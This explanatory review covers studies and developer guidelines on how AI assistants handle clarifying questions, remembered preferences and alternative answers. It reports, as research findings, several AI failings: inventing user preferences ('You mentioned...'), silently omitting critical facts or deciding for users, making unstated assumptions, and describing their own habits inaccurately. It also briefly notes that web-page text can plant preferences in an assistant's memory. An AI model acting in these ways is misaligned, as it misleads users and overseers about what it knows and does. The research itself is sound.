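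Researchers at Google developed an assistant that asks for missing details and tested it in four studies on people's own health questions. In the first, ten people with symptoms tried two versions. One gave an answer immediately and then asked questions, while the other asked at least four questions before answering. Eight preferred to wait for the answer. One participant said the questions made the exchange feel more like talking to a doctor.

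In the second study, the assistant gave long answers with questions in varying places, sometimes in the middle. Only one of ten participants answered any of the questions directly. Some hadn't noticed them, and others didn't think they needed to reply. One took them as "rhetorical questions to consider". So people can miss the benefit of a question even if they haven't decided that answering it is too much trouble.

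To make the questions more visible, the researchers moved the in-progress answer into a side panel and left only the questions in the main conversation. In the third study, six people preferred this layout and four preferred a single column. Everyone wanted the answer visible from the start rather than hidden behind a button.

The fourth study compared the resulting assistant with an ordinary version of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The 130 participants used both in random order, for at least three minutes each. The new assistant asked a specific clarifying question in 88% of its first replies, compared with 8% for the ordinary one. In a direct comparison, people found the new assistant more helpful, better tailored to their situation and better at understanding their goals, and they found its questions more relevant. They had no clear preference on ease of use, efficiency or which they would choose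 in future.

The questions made conversations about the cause of a symptom longer, with an average of 5.0 turns instead of 3.3. For other health topics, such as diets or treatments, conversations were slightly shorter with the new assistant, but the difference could be due to chance. In the second study, too, people who preferred the ordinary assistant tended to say they didn't need to narrow anything down.

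These results support asking questions alongside an answer, but they don't show how much of the benefit came from the questions. The two assistants in the fourth study also had different layouts, and the new one showed its best answer so far while it asked for more details. Participants had agreed to spend time on the study, so they may have been more patient than someone looking for a quick answer. The researchers asked participants how they felt about the conversations but didn't ask whether they ended up better informed.

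### Questions that don't help

Asking users about their preferences can make an answer worse. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation of leading models in which 29% of attempts to learn a user's preferences produced an answer that suited the user less well than a generic one.

Their own tests used simulated users who wanted an explanation of a problem in medicine, maths, common sense or social reasoning. An explanation could vary in 20 to 30 ways, such as its tone or use of stories, but each user cared about only two to four of them. The assistant could ask five questions to find out which ones. GPT-4.1 then wrote the explanation using the assistant's best guess about all of the user's preferences.

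The table shows how well the explanations suited the users. A score of 0% means the explanation was no better than one written without any information about the user, and 100% means it was as good as one written with full knowledge of their preferences. The ranges cover the four subjects.

| Method | Questions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Small Llama model, prompted to ask | 5 | 18–31% |
| The same model, trained to ask by reinforcement learning | 5 | 55–76% |
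| Assume everyone has average preferences | 0 | 72–82% |
| CAPE, the researchers' method | 5 | 77–87% |

On three of the four subjects, assuming average preferences worked better than having the trained model ask questions. In one medical example, the model asked eight users with entirely different preferences the same first three questions, about hands-on checks, storytelling and preventing errors, none of which mattered to any of them. In each conversation, the user answered four of the five questions by saying they had no strong preference, but the model didn't change its approach. Its training had rewarded only the final explanation, which made it hard for the model to learn which questions had helped.

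CAPE instead uses other users' complete profiles to learn which preferences tend to go together. If someone rejects a conversational tone, for example, it considers them more likely to want formal definitions and may ask about those next. It also uses each reply to predict preferences it never asks about.

CAPE adapts its questions to each user, a feature Bose and colleagues emphasize, but its explanations scored only 0.01 lower on a five-point scale when it chose questions at random. Asking everyone the same questions may therefore be acceptable if the questions are informative and the assistant interprets the replies correctly. The eight users got questions that were useless to all of them.

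The prompted model's low scores don't prove that asking is worse than not asking, because the average and CAPE both used data on other people's preferences, which the prompted model didn't have. An assistant without such data can't use the average instead.

Tests with simulated users can also miss problems that real people would notice. In a variant of the experiment, a trained model kept starting its questions with "You mentioned", followed by preferences the user had never expressed. The simulated user did not object, but a real person probably would have.

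### Remembering that someone likes short answers

An assistant that remembers past conversations can ask fewer questions, but it can also apply a remembered preference too broadly. Cahyono (2026), in *Remembered as Brief*, tested what happens when an assistant has stored the note "Prefers short, simple answers". Someone might say this about recipes and later ask about life insurance.

The benchmark has 100 everyday questions, each with a few saved facts about the user. Twenty of the questions involve choices that depend on the user's priorities, such as whether to buy term or whole life insurance. Cahyono kept the question and the saved facts the same and changed only what the assistant remembered about the user's preferences. Two AI judges checked whether each answer picked an option without explaining the trade-off, and an answer was counted as doing so only if both judges agreed.

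The table shows how often five models decided for the user in this way. In the last column, the assistant had no stored preference, but the user added "Please keep it simple" to the question.

| Model | No stored preference | Stored preference for short answers | Request to keep it simple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0% | 38% | 15% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | 33% | 55% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
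| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0% | 10% | 15% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3% | 3% | 30% |

When a user asked whether to take the train or fly to Edinburgh with two young children, Gemini recommended the train because it was greener and usually easier with children. With a few more words, Gemini could have added that flying might be quicker and left the decision to the parent. A user's preference for short answers is a good reason to suggest one film instead of three, but it doesn't show how they weigh time against carbon emissions. Text on a web page can also plant a preference for short answers in some models' memories, and this made the problem much worse.

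The stored preference also made the models leave out important facts. Across all 100 questions, the share of answers that lacked at least one critical point rose from 4–16%, depending on the model, to 12–64%. Most of these answers gave no sign that anything was missing. Their shorter length explains most of the loss, but a short answer can still include a warning. Gemini's 23-word answer about where to put a generator in the rain included the requirement that it be at least 20 feet from the house.

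Cahyono tested two remedies in a harder case, where the assistant had a stored memory that the user was anxious and preferred short answers, and the user also asked it to keep things simple. One remedy was an instruction never to omit anything that could change the decision, and to tell the user if it left out details. This made the models much better at disclosing that details were missing, but they still left out many critical points.

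The other remedy has two steps:

1. The model sees the question and the saved facts, but not the user's preferences. It lists one to three points the user must know, including the trade-off if the choice depends on their priorities.
2. The model then sees the preferences and writes a short answer that includes those points, with a line saying that more details are available.

With the two-step method, the share of answers in which the model decided for the user fell from 60% to 15% for DeepSeek, from 40% to 0% for Claude Haiku, and from 35% to 5% for Gemini, while GLM stayed at 15%. Each figure comes from only 20 answers, so small differences mean little. The share of Gemini's answers that lacked a critical point fell from 68% to 44%, compared with 58% for the simple instruction. Every model still omitted more than it did without any stored preference or request for simplicity. The method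 also requires an extra call to the model.

Cahyono had another AI model read the answers and say what it would do. Its plans were hardly any worse when the answers were incomplete, so the experiment doesn't show that people would make worse decisions. But the model could fill the gaps from its own knowledge, which many people asking about insurance couldn't do.

### How large are *c* and *q*?

The shop experiments suggest that *c* is small for simple options. Going from seven options to 34 adds 27 more to read. If the effort of reading each option were equal to 0.05 of the value of a suitable item, reading the extra 27 would take effort equal to 1.35 times that value. People would then have done much worse with large sets, but on average they didn't. Either *c* was below about 0.04 or people skipped most of the options.

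This is only a rough limit, since someone can be satisfied with a chocolate and still resent the time it took to choose it. But in the decision model, a menu of three films is worthwhile for *c* up to 0.2, so there is plenty of room for error. The case for a menu is strongest when people know their own tastes and can judge each option from a few words. It is weaker for insurance policies or laptops, which have many features to compare, and for people who are in a hurry or have asked the assistant to choose for them.

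The value of *q* depends heavily on what is at stake. Answering a question about a film takes about as long as answering one about a rash, but good advice about the rash is usually worth much more, so the effort is a smaller fraction of its value. This may be why most people in the first health study were happy to answer four or more questions before getting advice. Someone choosing a film for tonight may not want to answer even two.

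Questions are also less useful when the assistant already has a good default. In the tests by Bose and colleagues, CAPE's five questions raised scores by four to six percentage points over assuming average preferences, or about one point per question. On average, asking all five would therefore be worthwhile only if the burden of answering each one were less than about 1% of the benefit of a perfectly tailored explanation. A single question about film tastes can be far more useful, because the wrong kind of film may be useless to the user, while an explanation in the wrong tone can still help. People with unusual preferences probably gain more than average from questions.

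Patience varies between people too. In *PrefIx*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated users with different preferences for how an agent should work, including how often it should ask for confirmation. When four models adapted to these preferences, AI judges rated the users' experience 4% to 12% higher. Real people may differ more or less than the simulated ones, but an assistant can learn from how each person responds. If someone ignores a question about genres and asks for a title, the assistant should give them one.

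## What do developers tell their assistants to do?

Companies that build AI assistants have to decide how the assistants should respond by default. OpenAI sets out many of these decisions in its Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) calls the company's formal framework for model behaviour. Anthropic published a similar document, a constitution for its Claude models, in January 2026.

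Both documents describe how the companies want their assistants to behave, which can differ from what the assistants do. In the 27 October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) acknowledged that its models "do not yet fully reflect" it. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company added principles for teenage users to the Model Spec in December 2025, and in August 2026 it clarified how assistants should handle false premises. Neither summary mentions clarifying questions, alternative answers or variety.

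### When to ask

OpenAI's clearest reason for an assistant to ask a question is that a wrong assumption could do damage. In its example, a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. OpenAI wants the assistant to work out which actions depend on its assumptions about the user's goals, and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". In September 2025, OpenAI also told agents to stay within a scope agreed with the user and to prefer reversible actions.

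This matches the decision model, and it gives an assistant little reason to question someone who only wants a film suggestion.

Anthropic's constitution also says that an agent can waste a lot of time by stopping for a reply during a long task, so Claude should look for ways to keep working, such as making its choices clear and easy to undo.

OpenAI also ranks its instructions by how easily other people can override them. Hints from the context or the user's history can override a "guideline". For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate has implicitly allowed swearing. Only an explicit request can override a "user-level" default. thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the February 2025 version's instructions to ask clarifying questions and to be creative as guidelines, and its instruction to present any perspective as user-level.

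The difference matters for assistants with memory, because OpenAI doesn't want personalization in ChatGPT to override any rule that ranks above a guideline. So ChatGPT could rely on someone's past conversations instead of asking what kind of film they like, but it shouldn't treat those conversations as a reason to withhold one side of the death penalty debate.

Implicit overrides can still go too far. In Cahyono's tests, a remembered preference for short answers led most of the models to decide for the user more often.

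### One word or several?

In an example from Anthropic's constitution, a user asks for "a word that means happy". The user may want several words to choose from, so Anthropic warns that giving only one may be too literal. It also warns against interpreting a request too liberally, since someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want Claude to change its content.

Listing several options works well for synonyms because the list takes almost no time to read and the writer can tell which word fits the sentence. "Name a tree" looks similar but needs only one answer, so the assistant has to consider what the person will do with the answer, as well as whether they asked for one thing or several.

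OpenAI writes down defaults because it considers it impractical for an assistant to work out the best response from general principles each time, and thinks doing so would make the assistant less predictable. Its example is a request for code without further context, which an assistant could answer by explaining the code in detail or by simply providing something that runs.

That argument supports a predictable style of answer, such as always including a short explanation, but it doesn't settle whether two people who ask for a film recommendation should get the same one.

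### Contested questions

OpenAI and Anthropic both want their assistants to be balanced by default but able to argue for a particular view. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, from February 2025, describes an assistant that is objective by default but willing to explore any topic from any perspective. Anthropic wants Claude to give balanced information on contested questions and generally not to volunteer opinions on divisive political issues, though it also warns against false balance.

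Under these instructions, an assistant presents the range of reasonable answers by default and answers from a particular perspective on request. In research on pluralistic alignment, these behaviors are called Overton pluralism and steerable pluralism. The instructions don't require the assistant to give 60% of users one answer and 40% another.

OpenAI acknowledges that its aims can conflict. If a user wants to debate politics, the assistant has to reconcile its neutral stance with helping them explore ideas freely. Covering several views can also conflict with being brief. In 2026, OpenAI announced updates to ChatGPT's models meant to put the most important information first, reduce unnecessary caveats, and produce fewer "overly long or bullet-heavy responses". These changes make answers easier to read, but they could also lead a model to leave out a view or an alternative that the user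 needed.

An assistant can answer briefly without taking a side. For the question about moving away from ageing parents, it can explain in two sentences what each choice would protect, and the person can then ask for more about either one.

### Avoiding the same answer for everyone

In a passage on pluralism, Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to be wary of homogenizing or flattening the world's diversity. It doesn't specify how Claude should choose between equally valid answers, or whether an unusual default, such as Claude Fable 5's gouda, would be enough to meet this broad aim.

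OpenAI lists creativity and factual accuracy among the basic standards of good work. However, an assistant could meet the creativity standard in each conversation and still write the same poem for a thousand people.

This also affects how a company can check whether its models follow its instructions. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, March 2026) announced a set of tests for how well models follow the Model Spec. A test that grades one response at a time can detect a dull poem, but detecting a repeated one requires comparing many responses to the same request.

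### Buttons, drafts and plans

A company can also offer alternatives through its app's design. Many chat apps have a button that generates a new answer, and when Google launched its chatbot Bard in 2023, users could view several drafts of a response. These features let the user choose, but they can offer only as much variety as the model produces.

If a model answers "oak" 95% of the time and the button draws a new answer without considering the previous one, a user would have to generate 20 answers, on average, to see a different tree. Asking for "something else" in the same conversation avoids this problem.

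Full drafts also take a long time to compare, so an app can offer the choice before the model starts writing a long answer. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can ask the user a multiple-choice question, which is quicker to answer and shows people options they may not have considered.

In March 2026, OpenAI introduced another approach with GPT-5.4 Thinking, which can show a plan at the start so that the user can redirect it while it works. Users have to act only if they want something different. The approach works only if they notice the plan and can recognize a wrong assumption in it.

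### When a booking assistant should act, suggest or ask

Some researchers have written more detailed rules for a particular task. Lee, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *MAESTRO*, built an assistant for booking cinema tickets. It uses GPT-5.4 and guides people through six stages: film, cinema, date, time, seat and confirmation. At each stage, the assistant follows three rules:

| Situation | What the assistant should do |
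|---|---|
| The user has named an option, accepted a suggestion or said "choose for me" | Act |
| The user's preferences point to a best match, but they haven't chosen it | Suggest it and wait for confirmation |
| Several options remain and nothing the user said distinguishes them | Ask about their preferences |

The last row describes equally valid answers almost exactly. The researchers also forbid the assistant to invent a reason for choosing. For example, it must not pick the highest-rated film, the cheapest ticket or the nearest cinema unless the user has said that rating, price or distance matters.

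The assistant records the person's preferences, separating hard ones, which an option must satisfy, from soft ones. Suppose someone needs a film suitable for children and would prefer a short one. The assistant hides the unsuitable films, sorts the rest by length and highlights the shortest. It then asks whether the person wants that one, but keeps the other suitable films on the screen. The person can also bring back the hidden films with a button.

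This combines a menu, a suggestion and a question, so the user can respond to whichever they find easiest. The researchers also try not to read too much into a single choice, so if the assistant narrows the options and asks the user to pick one, it doesn't record the pick as a lasting preference. Someone who chooses a 7 pm showing because only two remain may not like evening films in general.

The ban on inventing reasons protects people from an assistant quietly deciding what matters to them. But it also rules out the popular default that the decision model recommends when answering a question takes too much effort. If a user says "choose for me" without stating any preferences, the assistant may choose a film but has no permitted reason to favour one. It has to pick, in Ullmann-Margalit's sense, and the three rules don't specify whether it should pick the same film for everyone.

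Lee and colleagues tested MAESTRO with 33 students, who booked tickets by text and by voice. They compared it with an ordinary chat assistant that had the same information about films and cinemas but no separate record of preferences and no way to rearrange the options on the screen. With MAESTRO, an average of 0.27 hard requirements per booking went unmet, compared with about 0.52 for the ordinary assistant. People completed the task correctly 76% of the time with MAESTRO and 64% with the ordinary assistant, but this difference could be due to chance.

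Both assistants followed the rules for when to act, suggest or ask, so the experiment can't show whether those rules helped. Because the students also received a list of preferences for each booking, the results show only that the system helped people apply preferences they already had. The experiment didn't test how the system would serve someone still working out what to watch.

Twenty-six of the 33 students chose a version of MAESTRO as their favourite, but it sent about 20 more messages per task than the ordinary assistant. The extra messages were especially annoying in voice mode, where people had to wait for it to finish speaking. The researchers conclude that an assistant should propose an action and wait for approval before committing the user to anything, and act alone only when the user can easily undo the result.

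### What agents do in practice

*AGENTHABIT* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines how agents behave when a task allows several reasonable approaches. Each of 18 models attempted 86 everyday tasks three times. A simulated user knew details missing from the opening request and could reveal them if asked. Another AI model then classified each agent's behaviour in 23 ways, including when it asked questions and how it presented alternatives.

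In one example, a parent wanted to limit a child's tablet use automatically. Claude asked which device the child had, while GPT gave instructions for several devices without asking. Either response could be reasonable. Claude's question requires a reply, but it saves the parent from reading irrelevant instructions.

Leaving an assumption unstated is harder to defend. Qwen and Google's models often filled in missing information without asking or telling the user, whereas the larger GPT and Claude models tended to state their assumptions. A traveller who relies on public transport might book a hotel before discovering that the assistant's plan requires a car. If the assistant had said it was assuming the traveller had a car, the traveller could have corrected it without answering a question first.

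Song and colleagues also asked 14 of the models to describe their own typical behaviour. The table compares the descriptions the models chose with how often the agents behaved that way in relevant tasks.

| Behaviour | Share of self-descriptions | Share of observed behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Asks questions both before and after the first substantial answer | 91% | 16% |
| Continues without asking when information is missing, but states its assumptions | 62% | 36% |
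| Gives several options with a choice or a rule for choosing | 55% | 17% |
| Explains when requirements conflict and offers an alternative | 100% | 43% |

The two columns don't have to match exactly. A model that does something 43% of the time, more often than anything else, would be right to call it typical every time. But this can't explain the gap in the first row. There were four options for when a model asks questions, so the most common one must account for at least 25% of the average behaviour, and asking both before and after the first answer accounted for only 16%. The 16% excludes agents that asked only before or only after, so it isn't the total share that asked.

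The models' answers may describe how a good assistant should behave, though the researchers caution that this is only one interpretation. Many of the answers also included less flattering habits, such as not visibly checking results. A developer who wants to know when an assistant asks questions should observe it rather than rely on its description of itself.

Written instructions don't always change these habits either. The researchers prompted two Gemma models to adopt their rarest behaviour in each category. When told to use decorative symbols throughout, the larger model did so in 98.4% of cases, up from 16.5%. When the prompt targeted how it handled missing information, the requested behaviour rose only from 1.6% to 11.6%, and in the smaller model it didn't increase at all. Companies can also train their models to follow their guidelines, so those guidelines may change behaviour more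 than these prompts did.

Models from the same company can also behave differently. On a scale where 1 means identical behaviour, the three GPT-5.6 models had an average similarity of 0.93, while the three Claude models averaged 0.77, slightly below the average for all pairs of models. Much of the difference among the Claude models was between Claude Opus 5 and the smaller, older Haiku 4.5.

All the users in the study were simulated, and the agents ran with the researchers' instructions, not those in the companies' own apps. Classifying the behaviour also involved judgement. Three people who labelled a sample all agreed on only 47% of the labels, although when there was a majority view, the AI judge matched it 84% of the time. The study is therefore better evidence of broad differences between models than of how often ChatGPT or Claude will question someone who asks for a film.
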